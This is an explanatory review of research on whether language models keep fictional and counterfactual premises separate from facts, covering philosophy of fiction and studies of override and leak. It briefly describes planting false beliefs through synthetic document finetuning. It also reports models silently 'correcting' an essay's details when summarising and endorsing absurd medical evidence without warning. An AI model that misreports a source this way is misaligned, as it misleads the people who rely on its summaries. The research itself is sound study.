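# Whether language models keep fictional and counterfactual premises apart from factual claims

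## What it means to keep a premise inside its frame

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. People use chatbots built on these models to look things up, but also ask them to suppose something false, write a story or play a character, often in the same conversation. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives an example of a false supposition: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The right answer is Italy, even though the tower stands in France and the text that models learn from repeats that fact many times.

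A *premise* is a statement to take as true for the purposes of a question, whether or not it is true. In this example, the premise is that Paris is in Italy. The *frame* is the status that a speaker gives to a statement, which may be fact, fiction, supposition or role. "Paris is in Italy" is a mistake in a geography lesson but unremarkable in an alternate-history novel, because the frame is different. An *in-frame question* asks for an answer as if the premise were true. An *out-of-frame question* asks about the real world, and it can come before, after or alongside the premise.

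A model can fail here in two ways. In an *override*, what the model learned in training replaces the premise in an in-frame answer: it answers "France" to the question above. In a *leak*, the premise turns up in an out-of-frame answer: the user drops the supposition, asks where the Eiffel Tower really is, and the model answers "Italy". (Yamin and colleagues use the phrase "contextual override" for nearly the opposite of the first failure, a premise that successfully displaces a stored fact, so the word needs some care in reading their paper.)

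### What a competent reader does

Someone who handles the Paris question well accepts the premise, keeps every fact that the premise does not affect, and drops the premise when the conversation returns to the real world. Yamin and colleagues describe the first two steps, in which the model has to suppress "Paris is in France" while keeping the link between Paris and the tower.

The second part matters because the premise doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. A reader who accepted the premise but set aside everything else she knew about Paris couldn't answer the question. A reader who applied the premise too broadly might conclude that the tower's engineer was Italian, or that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. Yamin and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes applied it where it was irrelevant.

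It can be hard to know when to drop a premise because the same words can call for different answers. *Telling the Tale*, a philosophy paper published online by Cambridge University Press in 2020, gives an example. On a general knowledge test, the correct response to "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" is "true". But if a naive tourist near Baker Street station asks whether it is true, the answer should be no, because Holmes is a fictional character. The person answering has to work out from the situation which frame the asker has in mind.

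For a model, the situation is mostly the text before the question. A question about Baker Street at the end of a ten-page detective story could belong to either frame, and it would be unfair to count an in-story answer as a leak if the user never signalled a return to reality. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by marking the return explicitly. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), items that open with "If cats were vegetarians" have the model choose whether families feed their cats cabbages or fish. When the second sentence starts with "In reality", the correct choice changes from cabbages to fish.

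Some of what a story says is also true outside it, and readers can keep that part. A reader of *War and Peace* who learns that Napoleon invaded Russia has learned something true. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that readers can learn from a novel when they and the author share an understanding that its general background matches the world. He added that fiction can spread error in the same way, because the author may be mistaken or may deceive readers who rely on that understanding. So only carrying over a false premise counts as a leak, and telling it apart from legitimate learning requires knowing which parts of the story the author made up.

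### Why a story contains more than its text

Philosophers have studied which facts a premise leaves unchanged mainly under the name of truth in fiction, and the usual starting point is Lewis (1978), *Truth in fiction*. Lewis treats a sentence such as "Holmes lived in London" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in London". The longer sentence can be true even though no such man ever lived. A theory of truth in fiction must then explain when a sentence with that prefix is true.

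Checking what the text states cannot be enough. *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) gives the example of Heathcliff and Catherine's last meeting in *Wuthering Heights*. Heathcliff wears the clothes of an eighteenth-century country gentleman in that scene, yet the passage doesn't mention his clothes. Readers supply such details from what they know of the world, since a novelist could not write them all down.

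Readers cannot carry every fact about the real world into a story, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that no famous detective called Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street in the real London, and that a reader who carried this fact into the stories would contradict them.

Lewis defined his filter using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. He considered the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and not as fiction. On his first analysis, a statement is true in the story if one of these worlds where the statement holds differs less from ours, on balance, than any of them where it fails. Holmes therefore has a liver, because a world in which he lacks one differs from ours in a way that the stories don't require. Whether his liver is of average size has no answer, which seems right.

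The first analysis makes too much true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then that is true in the Holmes stories, although nobody knows it and it has no bearing on them. Lewis's second analysis avoids this by measuring closeness from the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. But it also makes the community's convictions true in the story. God exists in any Victorian novel that leaves the question open, just because Victorian England was openly theistic. This kind of result is sometimes welcome. Badura and Berto suggest that one may want the Sun to go round the Earth in a mediaeval tale that never mentions astronomy.

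According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kendall Walton concluded from these cases that principles of this kind are only rules of thumb and that no single one governs how people read. Stacie Friend defends the simpler assumption that everything true in the real world is also true in the fiction unless the work excludes it. Even that does not cover everything readers add, since some of it comes from other stories. In a typical zombie story, zombies stumble rather than run even if the story never describes their gait, and readers could not infer this from any fact about the real world.

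The same method applies to bare suppositions, because Lewis's first analysis borrows from his account of "if" sentences. For the Paris question, the relevant worlds are those in which Paris is in Italy and which otherwise differ least from ours. The tower is still in Paris in those worlds, so it stands in Italy, and it presumably still dates from 1889. One could dispute the date, since the tower was built for a French world's fair and an Italian Paris might never have held one. Yamin and colleagues' wording invites the smaller change, and most people would answer accordingly, but an experimenter writing an answer key has to judge which other facts the premise changes. Some answers marked wrong may therefore reflect defensible readings of the premise.

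### One score, opposite failures

If we assume the smaller change, we can test a model with four questions. We ask which country the tower is in and what year it was completed, once each inside the frame and once each outside it. The table shows the answers of two imaginary models, one that ignores the premise throughout and one that accepts it and keeps applying it outside the frame.

| Question | Correct answer | Model that ignores the premise | Model that never leaves it |
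|---|---|---|---|
| Country, supposing Paris is in Italy | Italy | France (wrong) | Italy |
| Year, supposing Paris is in Italy | 1889 | 1889 | 1889 |
| Country, in the real world | France | France | Italy (wrong) |
| Year, in the real world | 1889 | 1889 | 1889 |
| Score | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The first model only overrides and the second only leaks, but their accuracy is identical. A third model that chose at random between France and Italy each time would also average 3 of 4. Worse, training the first model to respect premises might turn it into the second without changing its accuracy.

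Adding questions about facts the premise leaves unchanged does not help distinguish override from leak. Suppose the test covers ten facts about the tower, only one of which the premise changes, and asks about each fact inside and outside the frame. Both models now get 19 of 20 questions right and look nearly perfect. The questions about unchanged facts still help detect a model that lets the premise spread too far. But to tell override from leak, the experimenter needs the questions whose answers the premise changes, and must report the in-frame and out-of-frame results separately.

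The cat items show why it helps to report results inside and outside the frame separately. On their large set of machine-generated items, Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 preferred the vegetarian completion 53.7% of the time inside the frame and 51.9% of the time after "In reality", where that completion is wrong. The frame made almost no difference to its choices. GPT-3 did respond to the return to reality, with the share falling from 71.3% to 28.0%, but on a smaller set taken from a psychology experiment it fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures illustrate the method and don't show what current models can do.

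Difference scores can hide the same thing. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ask a model whether entities are real or fictional. They take the average probability of "real" over 24 real entities and subtract the average over 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. A fall from 1 to 0.5 could mean that the probability of "real" has dropped for real entities, or that it has risen for fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Readers need to see the two averages separately to tell which.

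### Where a model's information comes from

A model gets information by different routes, and override and leak look different depending on the route. The first route is training. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what word it predicts next. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Whatever the model retains from that text is its *stored knowledge*, which papers often call parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters.

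Language models are trained on a mix of fact and fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace this practice to 2018, when OpenAI trained the first GPT on about seven thousand novels and Google trained BERT on the same novels together with English Wikipedia. They also cite a journalist's count of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model, about a third of which were fiction. Next-word prediction rewards a good guess in a novel just as it does in an encyclopedia article, so a model learns about both the real Baker Street and the fictional detective who lives there in the stories. If a model learns to treat fact and fiction differently, it has to do so from cues in the text, such as genre, style and the surrounding sentences.

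*Finetuning* continues this process on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, and it also changes the weights. Companies finetune models to make them behave as assistants. Researchers can also use it to plant a false claim, for instance by finetuning a model on thousands of generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all imply the claim. This method is called *synthetic document finetuning*.

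*Context*, by contrast, is the text that a model can read when it answers, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer and the earlier conversation. Reading it does not change the weights. If a user supposes that Paris is in Italy and later starts a new conversation with none of the earlier text, the model no longer has access to the supposition.

When the premise is in the context and the contrary fact is in the weights, an override means the model relies on the weights when it should follow the context, and a leak is the reverse. This distinction is harder to apply when the model learns the premise through finetuning, because the premise is then also stored in the weights and can surface in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it.

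Sutradhar and Roger gave false claims to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, either in its instructions or through finetuning. For the first method, they put a claim in a tagged line of the instructions and asked questions that depended on it. When the original model went along with the claim, it almost always named the instructions as its source. Copies finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single false claim were much more likely to assert the claim as their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger count a claim as believed if the model acts on it without citing the instructions, and on simple questions the original model met that standard only 9% of the time. In this literature, "belief" is shorthand for behaviour such as asserting a claim, reasoning from it and defending it, and implies nothing about inner experience.

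Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to treat the claim as its own knowledge, so they scored every mention of the source as a failure. If the goal is to keep premises inside their frame, these mentions should probably count as successes, because an answer that begins "according to the facts provided" shows the user that the claim comes from those facts and not from the model's own knowledge.

A model's answers can mislead, because it may write the same sentence whether it is playing along with a story or has taken the story for fact. Researchers therefore also use a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that they train to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that were not in its training data, how it classifies a premise is some evidence of whether the model registers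 that premise as true.

Whether a statement counts as true also depends on the frame. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a given text, which may itself be fictional. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes a fiction category in its collection of true and false statements, and labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. A classifier trained on that sentence is trained on a different definition of "true" from one trained only on facts such as the boiling point of water.

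## When stored knowledge overrides the stated premise

The simplest questions asked within a fictional or counterfactual premise take one step, because the prompt states the answer or directly implies it. If a user writes that George Washington lives in India and then asks where he lives, the model only has to repeat "India." An answer of "the United States" can't come from a slip in a long argument, so questions like this are the clearest test of whether stored knowledge overrides the premise. Questions that take several steps add other sources of error, such as losing track of what the premise changes.

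Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of one-step questions comes from differences in what researchers gave the model and what they asked it to do. Some studies find that models correct premises nobody asked them to correct, while others find that models accept clinical evidence in favour of treating patients with a bowling ball.

### Vegetarian cats and cue words

The vegetarian cat example comes from a set in which Li and colleagues combined 128 items from a psychology experiment with 10,720 generated ones. They recorded which of two possible endings each model gave the higher probability. The counterfactual-world condition uses the supposition alone, and the counterfactual-to-reality condition adds "In reality" after it. The real-world condition opens with "Because cats are carnivores", and the baseline has no opening sentence.

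The table shows the percentage of generated items on which each model preferred the word that fits the supposition ("cabbages" in this example). That word is correct only in the counterfactual-world column.

| Model | Baseline | Real world | Counterfactual world | Counterfactual to reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 35.2 | 14.3 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
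| RoBERTa | 47.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 36.6 | 15.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

The first three columns suggest that every model except BERT can set aside its stored knowledge about cats. Those four all chose "cabbages" clearly more often after the supposition than without it.

The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. A model that processed "In reality" correctly should fall back to roughly its baseline, but GPT-2 and RoBERTa hardly moved, MPNet moved only a little, and BERT moved in the wrong direction. The word "vegetarians" may simply make "cabbages" more likely a few words later, regardless of what "if" and "In reality" mean. This simpler explanation fits both columns. On this reading, most of the models never used the premise and instead responded to a cue word that happened to favor the right answer in the counterfactual-world condition.

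GPT-3 is the exception, though it still chose "cabbages" after "In reality" about twice as often as at baseline. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated items helped GPT-3 by placing more words between "vegetarians" and the choice.

A further experiment replaced the cats with unspecified pets to remove the influence of stored knowledge. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so people feed them fish, while "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people feed them cabbages. Both openings contain the cue word "vegetarians". On the generated items, BERT chose fish 53.0% of the time after either opening. GPT-3 showed the largest difference, choosing fish 47.6% of the time after the "if" opening and 32.2% after the "because" opening, but it still chose cabbages more than half the time when the sentence implied fish.

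Any later test has the same problem. An answer that is correct under the premise is weak evidence that a model has adopted the premise, unless the test also includes items where the cue word suggests the wrong answer.

### Models that correct the premise

The Washington question comes from Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They tested 14 open models in 13 languages with prompts that placed famous people in the wrong countries and instructed the model to answer from the given fact. Meta's Llama-3-70B answered with an apology, adding that the fact was incorrect and that Washington had lived in the United States.

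The models made more errors on these items in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, languages in which they had also recalled real facts well. Aggarwal and colleagues infer a trade-off between recalling facts and following a false context. Their results fit the idea that a well-known fact is harder to override, but the study compares languages rather than individual facts, and the languages differ in other ways too.

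These models are old, but in *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) found the same tendency in OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2. To find out what each of six models believed, they asked it a set of questions in several phrasings and kept only the answers that stayed the same. Each model then read a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In their example, the model believes that flying boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, and the absurd passage attributes them to a dance party of aliens.

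When instructed to rely only on a passage, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with its stored knowledge. The conflict made little difference when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question.

Stored knowledge can also override a text's premise when nobody asks a question. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and had models summarise or rephrase the result. In their example, a student's essay makes Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If a model summarises the essay and calls him Chinese, the statement is true of Confucius but misreports the essay, so a teacher who read only the summary would not learn of the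 student's mistake.

When summarising, GPT-4o silently restored the original detail in a little over 5% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also made such corrections about twice as often as the 1-billion-parameter one. This would be expected if the corrections come from stored knowledge, since larger models have more of it. GPT-4o's rate also fell sharply over the course of a text, from 11.81% for details in the first quarter to 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Wikipedia articles tend to put their most important facts first, so importance may explain this drop as much as position does.

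Five per cent probably understates the tendency. Summaries leave out many details, and the researchers counted omissions separately, so the rate among details that the summaries mentioned is presumably higher. However, the researchers had not told the models to leave errors in. When they added a line telling the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge, the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell by about half.

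Stored knowledge can also distort the scoring of these experiments, because researchers often use a second model to grade free-text answers. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a grader, it rejected the answer that Catherine the Great lives in India, although the answer key said India. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, did not accept an answer that repeated this advice. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Such graders mark some faithful answers as wrong, so override rates based on their scores may be too high.

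### Models that accept a toaster as a treatment

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) report almost the opposite behaviour in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They built their dataset, MedCounterFact, from 203 clinical questions. Each question comes with reports of real randomised trials and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The researchers replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

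The nine models were more inclined to answer "uncertain" without the trial reports. With the reports in the prompt, they gave largely the same answers about the substitutes as about the real treatments. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Llama-3.1-405B did about as badly as models with around 8 billion parameters, and finetuning on medical text did not help.

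The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what happened. In one case a model observed that cocaine would not be part of an HIV regimen and questioned the article. Another model kept the SIM card but decided that it might be some flat, possibly absorbable material. A third simply planned to subtract the percentage in the standard group from the percentage in the "ladder arm". With trial reports present, up to 80% of the answers about toxic substances showed no awareness that anything was wrong. (Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did this classification, and it agreed with human judgement on 90% of a sample of 70.)

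Mo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tell real treatments from everyday objects. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered trial reports, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. This shift did not occur when the word was scattered through random sentences from other trials, so medical vocabulary alone doesn't explain it. This is a case study of one word in one model, but it suggests that the model started with its ordinary knowledge of toasters and stopped applying it as the reports went on.

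### What decides which side wins

Studies have disagreed for several years about whether models keep to their stored knowledge or follow a passage that contradicts it. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues reported that models kept to their stored answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues later reported that models switched to the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher, starts from these two results in the preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* and tries to resolve the disagreement.

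Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the coherence of the evidence. Longpre's team had swapped a name in an existing passage, whose other details still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that argued for the new answer. The preprint doesn't test this explanation directly, so it remains a plausible reading of other people's experiments. It would also help explain the contrast between the Wikipedia summaries and the trial reports. A model can often identify the real subject of an altered Wikipedia text from the unchanged wording, while the trial reports use the substitute treatment throughout.

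A passage can be coherent in this sense and still be implausible, such as a consistent account of an absurd trial of mustard gas. Sun and colleagues found that models told to use only the passage showed no strong preference for plausible passages over absurd ones.

The strength of stored knowledge matters too. In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata asked models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a given film, and sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the first condition, the model read a single sentence with a wrong answer and then the question. In the second, the model first gave its own answer, then the user said that a new source disagreed, supplied the wrong sentence and asked again. A third condition, on 100 of the questions, showed the wrong sentence but told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions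 on which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | New source disagrees, obscure facts | New source disagrees, famous facts | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

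After committing to an answer, four of the five models held on to famous facts much better than to obscure ones. (The preprint's safety discussion applies GPT-5.5's 94.6% to famous facts, but its results give 71.0% for those.) *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes the same tendency for models to rely on stored knowledge for facts they are confident about and on the context for less familiar ones.

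Part of this effect may be trivial. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, and the other models did worse, so on many obscure questions a model that adopted the wrong answer had no correct answer to give up. DeepSeek's low figures don't always mean that it kept its original answer, because about a quarter of its replies in the second condition gave neither answer.

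In the cat experiments, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that models shifted more strongly towards the counterfactual word when they had stronger knowledge of the real-world fact. They suggest this is because models have seen well-known facts more often in every kind of sentence, including hypothetical ones. Alternatively, the effect of strong knowledge may depend on the kind of premise. Someone who knows exactly what cats eat is harder to fool about it and better able to say what would change if cats were vegetarians. Strong knowledge could similarly help a model resist a false claim and follow an explicit "if", but none of these experiments varies both the strength of the knowledge and the kind of premise.

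Task wording had by far the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's data. When told to answer only from the document, all five models adopted the wrong answer almost every time, for famous and obscure facts alike. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini almost always ignored the same sentence, while Llama and DeepSeek followed the instruction much less reliably. The effect was clearest in Gemini, which by default adopted the new source's answer on nearly every question but resisted it well when told to, so its default deference was not due to an inability to recall the fact.

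Sun and colleagues found instructions less effective. GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, but its accuracy still fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one. With an absurd passage, it was 71.8%. Their passages were longer and more persuasive than a single sentence, while Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues also took their questions from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changes its answer after reading a good argument for another one has not followed the instruction but may not have said anything false.

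The difference in length may also explain why models followed a document almost perfectly in one study and not in the other. When a single sentence states the answer, the model mostly just has to copy it, and Sun and colleagues found that conflict with stored knowledge hardly affects copying. Models are more likely to override the document when they have to put its content into their own words.

The last factor is how the user words the claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) kept the false claim constant and varied its wording in 19 ways. For example, they asserted flatly that the capital of France is London, asked the model to suppose it, attributed it to Wikipedia, passed it on as a rumour or commanded the model not to forget it. Eighteen open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, answered two yes-or-no questions, one about Paris and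 one about London. A model counted as following the claim only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. The researchers left out facts that the model didn't already know.

Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were significantly more effective than other wordings, and hedged claims ("might be London") were less effective. Suppositions and counterfactuals were neither significantly more nor less effective. A competent reader would rank the wordings differently. Someone who says "Suppose London is the capital of France" is asking for answers on that basis, so the reader should give them. An angry demand to accept the same claim is no reason to change an answer about the real world.

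Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed the claims less than smaller ones, and that most models followed them less after finetuning as assistants. Qwen3 models followed them readily at every size. It is hard to tell whether the decline is an improvement, because a model should go along with a supposition but not a false assertion, and an average over all 19 wordings mixes the two. The decline may have been selective, since following stayed about the same between the medium and largest models for the group of wordings that includes suppositions, but that group also includes flat assertions and commands.

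### When a correction is the right answer

An answer from stored knowledge overrides the premise only if the question was asked within that premise. Otherwise, it may be exactly what the user needs. In Jeripity Venkata's second condition, the user asks a factual question, gets the right answer and objects that a new source disagrees. Nothing in that exchange suggests a story or a supposition, so a model that keeps naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* has made no mistake. The models that changed their answers about famous facts to match the context did worse.

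The Washington question is less clear. The prompt calls the falsehood a fact, which is a reason to correct it, but it also tells the model to answer from it. The instruction probably takes priority, so the model should answer India, though it could add that the real Washington lived in the United States. Likewise, a summary of the student's essay can keep the essay's placement of Confucius in the Civil War and note that it is wrong. The harm in the original example comes from correcting the essay without telling the teacher.

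The medical questions ask what follows "given these studies", so they are in-frame. A model that reports a benefit from mustard gas has read the altered trials correctly, but it gives no warning, and a patient could easily mistake the answer for advice. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know how a model should treat every false context, and they accept that faithfulness to the context is usually desirable. They object that a healthcare provider would question such evidence, while current models seem to have no threshold for doing so.

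Two remedies each made a pair of small models somewhat more likely to notice in their reasoning that the evidence was implausible, but the models still tended to follow the trials. In one, a second model flagged the implausible evidence in advance. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then saw that answer next to the trials.

In all three in-frame cases, the most useful reply gives the answer the premise requires and adds that the premise is false. Most of these experiments could not give credit for such a reply. Li and colleagues had models choose between two words, and Du and colleagues discarded every reply other than yes or no. Sun and colleagues did include a task that required the model to read two conflicting passages and report both answers and the disagreement. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradictory passage was plausible and 66.6 when it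 was absurd.

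## Drawing consequences from a false premise

A model that only has to repeat a premise can find the answer in the prompt. Working out what follows from the premise is harder, because the model also needs facts that the prompt leaves out. The Eiffel Tower question, for example, requires the model to drop one stored fact about Paris and keep another. The model has probably learned "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate fact, so it can reach the wrong answer without using either fact about Paris.

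For one-step questions, telling a model to use only the prompt or only its own knowledge was often enough to keep the two apart. Neither instruction works when the model has to draw consequences from a false premise, because the answer depends on both.

Networks of the kind used in language models can learn to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, trained small networks from scratch on number puzzles. Each puzzle lists pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u, where β is the same for every pair in the puzzle and u is a random amount that differs from pair to pair. The network must predict what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u must be 1, and if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network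 with the design of GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error. However, β changes from puzzle to puzzle, so the network never had to suppress a memorised answer.

### Rain, deserts and cacti

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. The paper is another version of the one that the Eiffel Tower question comes from. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a further cause and effect. Guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o answered either directly or after an instruction to think step by step. GPT-5 ran as a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The researchers also finetuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with the reasoning spelled out.

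| The premise | Example | Accuracy without finetuning | GPT-4o after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforces stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| adds to it | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | about 90% |
| contradicts it | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | about 50% | versions differ |
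| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | high, GPT-5 almost perfect | higher than before |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored above 95% when the premise reinforced what it had learned in training, but only about 50% when the premise contradicted it. GPT-5's score also fell, despite its longer reasoning. One version of the paper reports that finetuned GPT-4o scored about 75% under contradicting premises, while the version that includes GPT-5 describes the improvement from finetuning as marginal.

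Yamin and colleagues conclude that current models lack a reliable way to revise their knowledge on the fly. They suspect that companies have made the problem worse by training models to stay consistent with known facts, but they could not test this on GPT-4o or GPT-5.

A score near 50% could also mean that the questions have no clear answer. In the cactus example, the expected answer seems to be yes, because cacti grow in deserts. A careful reader could object that land turning into desert is bad for most plants, or that the premise doesn't mention cacti. The prompt adds to the ambiguity because it asks whether one event "logically" causes the other, which invites a strict reading, but its direct version then encourages the model to extrapolate beyond the context.

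It is also unclear what a contradicting premise is supposed to remove. Yamin and colleagues describe the premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, but the sentence the model reads only adds one. For example, a premise that rain makes deserts expand doesn't rule out that rain also causes floods.

The researchers had a language model write the chains of events. For the contradicting premises, they asked it for effects opposite to the normal ones, with "Obesity -> Weight Loss" as an example, and then had it continue the chain with ordinary effects. If the next link were healthier knees, it would be hard to say whether obesity causes healthier knees in a world where it causes weight loss, because someone who loses enough weight is no longer obese. The paper doesn't report that people checked the items or tried to answer them.

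I would therefore not read the 50% as the rate at which stored knowledge overrides the premise. The drop from the reinforcing premises is large, and override probably explains some of it, but a model that read every question strictly could also disagree with the answer key very often. The finetuning results are consistent with this, since finetuning raised accuracy to about 90% even on questions such as what Timmy eats when it rains, about which the model can't have much stored knowledge. The 160 examples may partly have taught GPT-4o how freely to extrapolate to match the answer key.

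### A toy world with clear answers

In the other half of their study, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an invented world, a random graph in which arrows of different kinds connect entities. Each arrow is a basic fact. In everyday terms, one arrow might run from the Eiffel Tower to Paris and another from Paris to France. Following both gives the inferred fact that the tower is in France. Because a fixed rule determines every answer, this design avoids disputes over the answer key. The training data included all the basic facts and some of the inferred ones, and training continued until the networks could also work out inferred facts that were not in the data.

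Then came finetuning on counterfactual questions. Each question changed one arrow and asked for the entity at the end of a two-arrow path. Yamin and colleagues used equal numbers of questions like these:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The premise names the subject of the question, so its relevance is visible in the prompt.
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The network has to retrieve the fact that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters.
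- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The premise is irrelevant, and the answer is still France.

The network learned to use the premise without learning when the premise applied. It first learned to repeat the last entity in the premise, which works for the Italy question but gives the wrong answer, "Canada", for the New York question. Later in finetuning, accuracy got worse again on questions like the Italy one. It never became good on questions like the New York one, although they made up a third of the finetuning data.

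Finetuning can damage what a network has already learned, so the researchers also finetuned it on a task with no false premise, in which it had to write out the intermediate entity before the answer. It quickly reached 100%, so the difficulty seems to come from the counterfactual questions rather than from finetuning in general.

Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the worst type of question, and did so sooner when a special symbol marked each question as counterfactual. However, in one version of the paper the added questions slowed the learning of facts, and according to the other version, they can harm performance on factual tasks.

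*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that training data mainly covers the factual side of such questions, which would fit this result. Text can record what happened after an event, but not what would have happened without it. This explanation can't be complete for commercial models, since their training text includes many novels and suppositions. But novels seldom spell out, question by question, which facts their premises change and which they leave alone.

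The networks finetuned in the toy world used the premise too much, whereas GPT-4o mainly had trouble when a premise contradicted its knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the factuality training of commercial models, but this is a guess. On questions with irrelevant premises, finetuning lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, much as it had in the toy world, but raised the accuracy of GPT-4o. So the toy experiment is better evidence about a possible side effect of finetuning, especially in small models, than about why large models fail. The networks in the main experiment also had to answer immediately. A model that first writes down that the tower is in Paris can then compare that sentence with the premise, which makes it much easier to tell whether the premise is relevant.

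### Adding in base 9

Models from before the reasoning era already showed this difficulty. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models could do under the usual conditions and changed one condition in each. For example, they moved addition from base 10 to base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 15 + 26 is 42, because 5 and 6 make one nine with two left over. The method of adding and carrying stays the same, so a model that had learned the general method should do about as well as before. Most of these premises change a convention rather than a fact about the world, but they also require the model to drop one default and keep everything else.

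A model could fail such a test just by missing the changed condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added *comprehension checks*, much easier questions whose answers depend on the new condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step.

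| Task and changed condition | Usual condition | Changed condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
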